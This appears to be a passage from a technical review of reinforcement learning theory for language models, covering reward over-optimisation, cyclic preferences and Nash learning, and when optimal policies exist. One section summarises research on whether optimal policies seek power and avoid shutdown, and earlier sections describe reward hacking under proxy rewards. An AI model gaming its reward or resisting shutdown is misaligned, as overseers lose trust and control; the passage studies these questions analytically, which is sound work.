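| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 99.9% |

Before training, the reward looks informative because it correctly ranks the two responses that make up 98% of the output. Mild optimisation favours the better of these two. Stronger optimisation favours the rare response whose reward is wrong, so quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

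Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a synthetic setting. They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and trained proxy reward models to imitate it. They then optimised the proxies with reinforcement learning or best-of-n and tracked the gold score. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score was close to d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and falls back to zero at 54.6.

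In this setting, a KL penalty could limit how far the policy moved. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to those in the dataset. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data don't determine a single curve.

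Recent experiments show similar declines with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models rewarded for meeting a list of written criteria. In a medical run, the gold score, measured on questions not used in training, peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and by step 600 the gap had widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

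*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an earlier and sharper decline in legal reasoning. It used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell within the first 45 of 476 steps:

| Step | Logged divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

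By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

The logged divergences look too small to explain the early fall. If they measured the divergence of whole responses to the test questions, expected accuracy could change by at most about 8 percentage points between steps 15 and 45, by Pinsker's inequality, but measured accuracy fell by 17. The logged values may be per-token averages, which would be much smaller than the divergence of a whole response. They also come from training batches, not the test questions, and with only 84 test questions, some of the fall could be sampling error. A small logged divergence is therefore weak evidence that a policy is still close to its starting point.

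Over-optimisation is common but not inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) claims that too much training against a flawed score will eventually lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, in which the proxy score equals the true reward plus a constant. It gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so increasing n in best-of-n sampling does no harm.

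Errors in the proxy matter most among the responses it ranks highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tests this by reversing parts of a correct ranking. If the proxy reverses the order of the top half, for example, the response it ranks highest is only of median quality. Strong optimisation then does little better than the reference policy, even though the proxy ranks the bottom half perfectly. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate divergence.

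More human comparisons can improve the proxy, but with diminishing returns. The survey reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much M comparisons can help. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that each response is a possible answer to any given prompt with probability p. For any policy with an expected divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

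σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part holds because a policy that stays close to the reference policy can't produce rare, excellent responses often enough. The M part holds because comparisons give information only about the responses in them, of which there are at most 2M. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, so allowing more than 6.4 nats of divergence doesn't raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 5%.

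They tested the predicted pattern using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The reference policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. A gain proportional to √min{log M, K} fitted the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, for both best-of-n and a method that reweights the reference policy. This is somewhat surprising, because in their theory a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, while a real reward model can generalise to similar ones.

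## Preferences that no single reward can represent

Some preferences cannot be represented by any reward function. They fall outside discussions of over-optimisation, which assume a true reward that the learned one gets partly wrong. Whether a reward function can represent a set of preferences does not determine whether some available policy is best by those preferences, or vice versa.

### Five axioms for a reward

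Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. The five axioms mentioned earlier are the exact conditions on this ranking for a reward function, together with discount factors, to represent the goal:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good |
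| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by γ(t) |

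The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which hold exactly when the ranking follows the expected value of some utility function u. The fifth allows utility to be calculated one step at a time. If step t comes before history h, the utility of the whole is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step.

None of the axioms concerns which policies are available, so they can't guarantee a best one. The earlier reward f(a) = a on the open interval represents a preference for larger numbers, but it has no maximum. Bowling and colleagues assume finitely many actions and observations, which excludes the interval, but the wine example can satisfy that assumption. Each year the owner either opens the bottle or waits, and a bottle opened in year n tastes good with probability 1 − 1/n. A reward of 1 for a good taste represents the owner's preferences,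 but opening the bottle a year later is always better.

Conversely, preferences can break an axiom and still have a best option. Suppose a buyer has lexicographic preferences over cars, comparing them by expected safety and using expected speed only to break ties. Car A is safe and slow, B is unsafe and fast, and C is unsafe and slow. A lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C is safer than B for every p > 0, so the buyer prefers it to B. At p = 0 the lottery is just C, which is worse than B. No p makes the buyer indifferent, so continuity fails and no reward represents the preferences. For example, if A, B and C have rewards of 1,000,000, 1 and 0, the lottery has a lower expected reward than B when p is below one in a million. Car A is still the buyer's best option, and these rewards also rank it first, even though they get other comparisons wrong.

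If safety and speed can each be any number from 0 to 1, no real-valued function can represent even the ranking of the cars themselves by safety first and then speed. Each level of safety would need its own interval of values, running from the slowest car to the fastest, and the intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many levels of safety. The ranking still has a best car, the one that scores 1 on both safety and speed.

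Constraints can break independence. In the earlier pollution example, total pollution may be at most half of what always polluting would produce. Never polluting earns 0 and meets the limit, while always polluting earns 1 and exceeds it, so never polluting ranks higher. Mixing each option equally with never polluting reverses the order, because the first mixture still earns 0, while the second earns 1/2 and just meets the limit. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. In the pollution example, the equal mixture of always and never polluting is the optimal policy, but no reward can make it better than both of its parts, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

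*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) presents tasks that no reward can express if it depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent presses left or right in one room, then left or right in another, and its task is to press a different button in each room. Two of the four policies succeed, left then right and right then left. Taken together, these two policies press each button once in each room. The two failing policies do the same, so both pairs have the same total value under any such reward. The successful policies therefore can't both have a higher value than both failing ones. Bowling and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to a violation of the fifth axiom. A reward that depends on both presses can express the task.

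### Three annotators and a cycle

Bowling and colleagues defend transitivity on the grounds that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. A group's preferences can be cyclical, however, even if every member's are coherent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If a policy always gives the same response, there is another response that two of the three annotators prefer.

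A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes, with each pair compared equally often, gives all three responses the same reward. A best fit exists because every response has both won and lost. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate. Each response wins half of its comparisons, and equal rewards reproduce that. But equal rewards also predict an even split for every pair, when the true split is always 2 to 1. The loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model that uses the true probabilities.

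*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same cycle to show that a larger reward model can't remove the difference. Each win has log-odds of ln 2, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2, but differences in reward around any cycle add up to zero.

The tie between the rewards also depends on how the responses are sampled. Suppose the policy that generates the responses to be compared produces A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time. Pairs of A and B are then twice as common as each of the other pairs, and the fitted rewards are 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A policy that maximises this reward always gives A, although two-thirds of the annotators prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards depend on the sampling policy whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't match the preferences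 exactly.

Even when preferences contain no cycles, a reward may not match the preference probabilities. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that, ties aside, some reward ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Wills and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward can match the probabilities only if the log-odds add up to zero around every three responses. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, there is no cycle, but a Bradley–Terry reward that matches the first two probabilities would have A beat C 69% of the time.

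The fitted reward may not even rank the majority's favourite first. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has a higher average win rate, 74% against 51%, so the fit gives B the highest reward.

### A policy that no other policy beats

In the three-annotator example, a policy that picks A, B or C with equal probability has a better worst case than any single response. Against A, it ties when it picks A, wins a third of the time when it picks B, and wins two-thirds of the time when it picks C. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins half the time on average. The same holds against B and C, so no policy beats it more than half the time.

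In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call a policy π* a minimax winner if P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π′. Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, with ties counted as half a win. A minimax winner is also called a von Neumann winner.

With finitely many responses, a minimax winner always exists. Define a policy's guarantee as its lowest win rate against any opponent. The guarantee is a continuous function of the policy's probabilities, which form a compact set, so some policy π* attains the highest guarantee, v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some opponent can hold every policy's win rate to at most v. That opponent wins at least 1 − v against every policy, and no opponent can guarantee more. Both players choose from the same responses, so their highest guarantees are equal.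 Hence v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2 and π* is a minimax winner.

If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The proof depends on letting players randomise, because the cycle has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one response. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, every equilibrium randomises among at least three responses if and only if no single response beats all the others. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium always gives that response, so it chooses A in the example where the Bradley–Terry fit favours B.

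### Learning an equilibrium

Munos and colleagues propose training language models towards this equilibrium, a method they call Nash learning from human feedback. They train a preference model instead of a reward model. It takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other.

Swamy and colleagues extend the idea to whole sequences of actions. They assume that the available policies form a convex and compact set, so a minimax winner exists by Sion's theorem, a generalisation of von Neumann's. Because the game is symmetric, their algorithm needs only one policy, which plays against itself. The policy generates several sequences, a judge compares them in pairs, and the reward for each sequence is its share of wins. The average of the policies over training approaches a minimax winner.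 In their test with intransitive preferences, their algorithm consistently found the minimax winner, while the method with a reward model always settled on a deterministic policy.

Softmax policies don't form a compact set. If one response beats all the others with certainty, a softmax policy can only approach the equilibrium, as in the earlier example with two actions.

### What a KL penalty changes

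Without a penalty there may be many equilibria. If annotators are indifferent between all responses, for example, every policy is a minimax winner. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, so that the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium when there are finitely many responses. Against a fixed opponent π′, the win probability P(y ≻ π′) acts as a reward for response y. The best reply therefore has the familiar closed form, proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π′)/β), and the equilibrium policy is a best reply to itself.

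There can be only one equilibrium policy. If there were two, each would get a payoff of 1/2 against itself and, because best replies are unique, less than 1/2 against the other. The two players' payoffs would then add up to less than 1 when the policies played each other, which is impossible because they always add up to 1.

The table gives the equilibrium for the three-annotator cycle when the reference policy strongly favours A:

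| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 29% | 37% |

C gains first because it beats A, the most common response. The Bradley–Terry fit assigns equal rewards, so its penalised optimum would be the reference policy at every β.

Munos and colleagues use an algorithm called Nash-MD to find this equilibrium. Each step improves the policy against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. When the algorithm can set each response's probability separately, the divergence of the equilibrium from the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps.

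Munos and colleagues also trained language models to summarise text, using PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One version of Nash-MD beat a reward-trained model 59.8% of the time. A model trained only to beat the reference policy beat the reward-trained model just 14.8% of the time, which suggests that the choice of training opponent matters a great deal. They caution that the comparison with reward training isn't fair, because the two approaches rely on different learned models.

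### The larger-integer game

With infinitely many responses and no penalty, the existence of an equilibrium is again an assumption. Suppose annotators always prefer the longer response and there is no limit on length. The game is then equivalent to one in which each player tries to name the larger integer. For any policy, there is some n such that its responses reach n tokens less than 1% of the time, so an opponent who always writes n tokens wins more than 99% of the time. Therefore no policy is a minimax winner, and the game has no equilibrium.

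This failure is worse than the one in the wine example, where some policies came arbitrarily close to the supremum. Here an opponent can push any policy's win rate arbitrarily close to zero, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above zero, and there are no near-equilibria either. The proof for finite sets fails because the set of probability distributions over infinitely many lengths isn't compact. Probability can move to ever longer responses until, in the limit, none is left on any length.

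Preferences for longer responses contain no cycle, and a reward equal to length ranks every pair correctly. Even if annotators prefer the longer response only 60% of the time, an opponent can win almost 60% of the time against any policy, which rules out an equilibrium.

Capping response length restores an equilibrium, in which both players always write responses of the maximum length. The KL penalty restores one without a cap. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the penalised equilibrium gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its reference probability, because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The policies within these limits form a convex, compact set even when there are infinitely many responses, since the reference policy gives very little probability to extremely long ones. Best replies stay in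 this set and vary continuously with the opponent's policy, so Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees a policy that is a best reply to itself.

The earlier reference policy continues after each token with probability 0.99, so its median response length is 69 tokens. If, as before, the longer response always wins, the median length in equilibrium is about 97 tokens at β = 1, 500 at β = 0.1 and 5,000 at β = 0.01. When each token instead earned a reward of 0.01, there was no optimum at the two lower values of β.

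### How often real preferences contain cycles

The usual preference datasets often can't be used to answer this question, because they have only two responses to each prompt and a cycle needs at least three. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists common causes of intransitivity: near ties, subjective tasks, and groups of annotators who disagree. It doesn't report how often intransitivity occurs. Its data pipeline corrects or down-weights comparisons whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model, so curated data may contain fewer cycles than the raw annotations.

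Dong and colleagues provide indirect evidence from three real datasets: Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench. They split a reward model's excess loss into a part due to treating different responses as identical and a part due to pooled preferences that no reward can fit. As the model's representation of responses became more detailed, the first part shrank and the second grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Preferences with a consistent order can also contribute to the second part, as in the 60% example, so it isn't a measure of cycles.

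Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three annotators rank responses according to a certain random model, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, three annotators rank the responses at random. Any three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18, so ten responses, which contain 120 such triples, produce almost seven cycles on average. These cycles are a weak guide to what people in general prefer. The whole population in this case is evenly split on every pair, so equal rewards would represent its preferences exactly. The cycles arise only because a small panel produces majorities by chance.

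More measurements exist for language models acting as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo made intransitive judgements in all four test scenarios. These were generally more common when the competing models were close in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo made more of them. This pattern suggests that many of the intransitive judgements are errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model's choices can mix several coherent orderings, as the three annotators' votes do.

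*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a standard test of language models, but it treated performance metrics such as accuracy and running time as the voters. The criterion was also easy to meet, since a subject counted if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three models. None of these figures measures how often human preferences over responses are cyclical.

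### Whether an equilibrium is a best policy

No other policy beats an equilibrium policy, but that does not make it the best. In the three-annotator cycle, the equilibrium policy picks a response at random, and most annotators would have preferred a different response to the one it picks. If all the available responses are harmful, the equilibrium policy will be harmful too. Wu and colleagues concede that calling the equilibrium policy "optimal" is a slight abuse of the term.

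Maximising expected reward can conflict with finding the equilibrium even when a Bradley–Terry reward represents the preferences exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2 for responses 1, 2 and 3. Without restrictions, response 2 is best on both criteria. But if a policy must give response 1 exactly twice as often as response 2, the highest expected reward is 0.73, which comes from giving response 1 two-thirds of the time and response 2 one-third of the time. Always giving response 3 has an expected reward of 0.69, but it beats the other policy with probability 50/99. The criteria favour different policies because expected reward depends on how much better a response is, and the equilibrium depends only on how often it wins.

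Defenders of the equilibrium reply that when pooled preferences contain a cycle, no response is best. Swamy and colleagues argue that randomising at least avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium is more stable than a policy that maximises the fitted reward. Suppose 34% of people share annotator 1's ranking and 33% share each of the others. The equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities 34%, 32% and 34%, while the reward-maximising policy always gives A, even though 66% of people prefer C to A. If 1% of people switch from annotator 1's ranking to annotator 2's, the equilibrium probabilities change by at most two percentage points, but the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to B.

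## Which results need an optimal policy and which do not

Many theorems are stated in terms of an optimal policy π* but depend only on its value. If no policy attains the supremum V*, such a theorem usually still holds with V* in place of the value of π*. Theorems about what π* does, and proofs that substitute a formula for π*, require a policy that attains V*.

| Type of result | Does it need an optimal policy? |
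|---|---|
| Convergence of value iteration | No |
| Bounds on regret or sample complexity | Usually not |
| Bounds that depend on which states π* visits | Yes, as written |
| Policy iteration | It needs a best action in every state at every round |
| Claims about what π* does | Yes |
| Proofs that substitute a formula for π* | Yes, and every term in the formula must be finite |

### Results about value

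Abel and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's textbook on the aim of reinforcement learning: "Trying to maximize a quantity does not mean that that quantity is ever maximized." Abel and colleagues then ask whether regret and sample complexity still apply once researchers stop looking for optimal solutions. Both usually still apply when the only difficulty is that no policy attains V*.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the gap between the total reward an optimal policy would have collected and the total the learner actually collected. Their MDPs are finite, so an optimal policy exists, but the definition uses only its value. Suppose a learner follows policies π₁, …, π_T in T successive episodes, and a proof shows that for every policy π,

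T·V^π − (V^π₁ + … + V^π_T) ≤ B(T),

where B(T) doesn't depend on π. Taking the supremum over π on the left replaces V^π with V* and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The result is a regret bound against V*, whether or not any policy attains it.

In the earlier problem, for example, action a earns a and the actions are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. A learner that plays 1 − 1/(t + 1) in round t has a regret of about 6.5 after 1,000 rounds. Its average regret per round goes to zero, although no action is optimal.

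The argument needs more care when the bound depends on π. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study algorithms that repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. Several of their bounds contain a mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of discounted time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. A near-optimal policy can replace the optimal one, but the coefficient may then grow as ε shrinks. In the wine problem, policies closer to the supremum open the bottle later, so the coefficient can grow without limit if training rarely starts in late years.

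Their bound for the natural policy gradient algorithm has no such coefficient. It guarantees a policy within ε of the optimum after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 iterations.

Chen and colleagues state that after k rounds of either value iteration or policy iteration, the error in the action values is at most γ^k times the initial error. Only the value iteration bound extends to the open interval. If the choice repeats forever with γ = 0.9 and value iteration starts from zero, the largest error after k rounds is exactly 10 × 0.9^k. Policy iteration can't complete its first round, because it has to switch to the best action and there isn't one. Peng and colleagues define policy iteration only for problems in which every candidate value function has a greedy policy.

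### Claims about behaviour

If a problem has no optimal policy, the claims "every optimal policy accepts shutdown" and "every optimal policy resists shutdown" are both true, because there is no optimal policy to contradict either one. A proof that begins "let π* be an optimal policy" can therefore be valid at every later step without establishing anything about any policy.

Substituting a formula for π* carries the same risk, as in the derivation of DPO and in Theorem 4 of "Catastrophic Goodhart".

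### Softmax policies

Sometimes an optimal policy exists but lies outside the class that an algorithm searches, as in the earlier example of a softmax policy with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 0. Researchers call such a one-state problem a bandit and its actions arms. The policy takes the better arm with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between its two parameters. The table shows gradient ascent from equal parameters with a step size of 0.4:

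| Updates | Difference d | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 0.838 |
| 100 | 4.29 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 6.67 | 0.9987 |
| 10,000 | 8.99 | 0.99987 |

The expected reward converges to 1 while d goes to infinity.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the value from every state also converges to V* in any finite discounted MDP, if the softmax policy has a separate parameter for each state–action pair. They assume exact gradients, a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, and a positive probability of starting training in each state. The theorem doesn't give a rate or establish that the parameters converge. Agarwal and colleagues note that softmax policies reach a deterministic optimum only by "sending the parameters to infinity", yet they also call the softmax class complete, meaning that it can represent any policy. With finite parameters it can't represent a deterministic one,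 but this doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof deals with diverging parameters directly.

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show that the shortfall in value after t updates is at most a constant divided by t, and that it can't shrink faster than that. For a bandit with K arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and equal starting probabilities, their upper bound is 5K²/t, or 20/t with two arms. Their lower bound for this example is 1/(6t) once t is large. The shortfall in the table is about 1.25/t, which lies between these bounds. They write the objective as a maximum over parameters, although in such cases it is only a supremum.

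The constant depends on the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training, and it can be very large. In one example, three arms have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best arm and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that on some larger MDPs, softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or longer to bring the shortfall below even a fixed constant.

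The assumption about starting states also matters. Mei and colleagues describe an MDP made up of bandits with no way to move between them. If training never starts in one of the bandits, the gradient for its parameters is always zero, so the policy there never improves.

An entropy bonus gives the bandit an optimum at finite parameters, and Mei and colleagues prove that gradient ascent approaches it exponentially fast. However, the policy at this optimum still chooses the worse arm some of the time.

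### Do optimal policies seek power?

Some AI safety researchers argue that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this claim for finite MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

To illustrate the argument, consider an agent that can shut down or enter a room with two exits, B and C. Shutdown, B and C are all permanent, and the agent maximises average reward. The rewards of these three final states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. Shutting down is optimal in two of them and entering the room in the other four. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and B turns any assignment that favours shutdown into one that favours the room, so assignments that favour shutdown can't be the majority.

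Turner and colleagues generalise this swapping argument. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the remaining outcomes. Then, ignoring ties, average-optimal policies end up in the larger set for at least half of the ways of permuting the rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's score.

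The argument from this theorem to the behaviour of real AI systems has several premises.

Turner and colleagues cite Puterman's textbook for the premise that an optimal policy exists. They assume finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, and they treat average reward separately. Optimal policies exist for both discounted and average reward, so the premise is sound.

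The larger set of outcomes gives the agent more power. A state's power is the average, over many reward functions, of the best value an agent can achieve from there, leaving out the reward for the state itself and rescaling for the discount factor. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the room has 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. This measure uses only optimal values, so it could be defined with a supremum. An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

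**Most reward functions are a guide to the one that developers will use.** The theorem counts every permutation of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but note that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The weakest premise is that trained systems behave like optimal policies. An appendix to the same paper describes an environment with 10^(10^10) actions. Going left leads to a room with two exits, each opened by half of the actions. Going right leads to a room with three exits, but two of them each need one specific action to open. With rewards drawn as before, an optimal agent has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two exits that need a specific action, so its power on the right is only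 1/2, and going left is the power-seeking choice for it.

Turner and colleagues say that their results "only apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs", although they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the reward it receives, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They show that any decision-making that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable.

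Suppose an agent in the example with three final states chooses each state with probability proportional to the exponential of that state's reward. The probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% for the states with rewards 3, 2 and 1. This agent isn't optimal, but it is more likely to enter the room than to shut down in four of the six assignments.

Applying the theorem to a trained system now requires checking whether the system is retargetable. A system that shuts down regardless of its reward function is not retargetable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* keeps a similar condition for trained systems, predicting that they will tend to seek power only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Whether learned policies do this is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

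### Optimal policies that cannot be learned or computed

Suppose an agent must never enter a dangerous state. At each step, it can take a safe action or one that leads to that state with a tiny probability p. Always taking the safe action is optimal and certain to succeed, but an agent that always takes the other action will eventually enter the dangerous state with probability 1.

No fixed number of steps N is enough for an agent to learn reliably which action is safe. If p is 1/(100N), the agent will see no danger in N steps at least 99% of the time, whichever action is safe. It then has no evidence about which action to choose, so in at least one of the two possible cases it chooses the wrong one about half the time or more.

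"Never enter the dangerous state" is an objective in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on sequences of events. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) examine when an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for such an objective, with high probability, after a bounded amount of experience. They prove that this is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met the objective. Ten steps are enough for "avoid the dangerous state for ten steps", but no fixed number is enough for "never enter the dangerous state", because the agent could still enter it later.

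Discounting removes the difficulty in this example, even though the agent still can't tell which action is safe. If it receives a reward of 1 for every safe step and γ = 0.9, always taking the risky action with p = 10^(−6) lowers its value from 10 by only about 0.00009.

Even an agent that knows its environment completely may be unable to compute an optimal action. Suppose it must bet on one of two computer programs, P and Q, and earns a discounted reward of 1 when its chosen program halts. One of the two bets must be optimal, but no algorithm can pick an optimal bet for every pair of programs. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write P and Q so that each runs it on the pair P and Q, then loops forever if the algorithm chose that program and halts otherwise. The algorithm's bet would earn nothing, while the other bet would earn a reward.

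A near-optimal bet is easy to compute. With γ = 0.9, the agent can run both programs for 44 steps and bet on the first to halt. If neither halts by then, it can bet on either and lose less than 0.01.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no algorithm can find AIXI's optimal policy, even one that can keep revising its answer before settling on an action. Such an algorithm can find an ε-optimal policy.

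### Replacing "optimal" with "ε-optimal"

When no optimal policy exists, the standard substitute is an ε-optimal policy. This works well for claims about value, but claims about behaviour need a separate proof, because two policies with nearly equal values can act very differently.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, a policy that acts optimally for 44 steps and arbitrarily afterwards loses at most 0.097. It is therefore 0.1-optimal, but we cannot infer from this how it acts from step 45 onwards.

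A near-optimal policy's behaviour on the first step is easier to bound. Suppose that taking some action first leaves the expected return at least g below the supremum, even if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. A policy that takes this action with probability p loses at least pg, so an ε-optimal policy takes it with probability at most ε/g. In the earlier two-state example, staying in A for one step loses 0.8 when γ = 0.9, so a 0.1-optimal policy stays on the first step with probability at most 12.5%. If a stationary policy is ε-optimal from every state, the same bound applies whenever it visits a state. The proof assumes that g is positive, but not that an optimal policy exists.

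The power-seeking example shows what happens without a guaranteed gap. Again, let the rewards of shutdown, B and C be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The table considers only deterministic policies and shows how often every ε-optimal policy makes the same choice:

| ε | All enter the room | All shut down | Either choice is ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
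| 0.3 | 38% | 11% | 51% |

Most reward functions still make it optimal to enter the room. But at ε = 0.3, about half of them allow a near-optimal policy to either enter or not enter.

A KL penalty can rule out such differences in behaviour. Any policy π falls short of the penalised optimum by β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the optimal policy, so an ε-optimal policy has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from π*. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of responses differ by at most √(ε/(2β)), which is about 7 percentage points when β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. This argument needs π* to exist, because it compares every near-optimal policy with π*.

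### A checklist for "let π* be the optimal policy"

1. **Which policies are allowed?** If the text maximises over softmax policies or another restricted class, check whether that class contains an optimum.
2. **Are there finitely many states and actions, with γ < 1?** If so, and if the agent may use any policy, a deterministic stationary optimal policy exists. Chen and colleagues introduce π* with the words "As is well known", but only after stating these assumptions.
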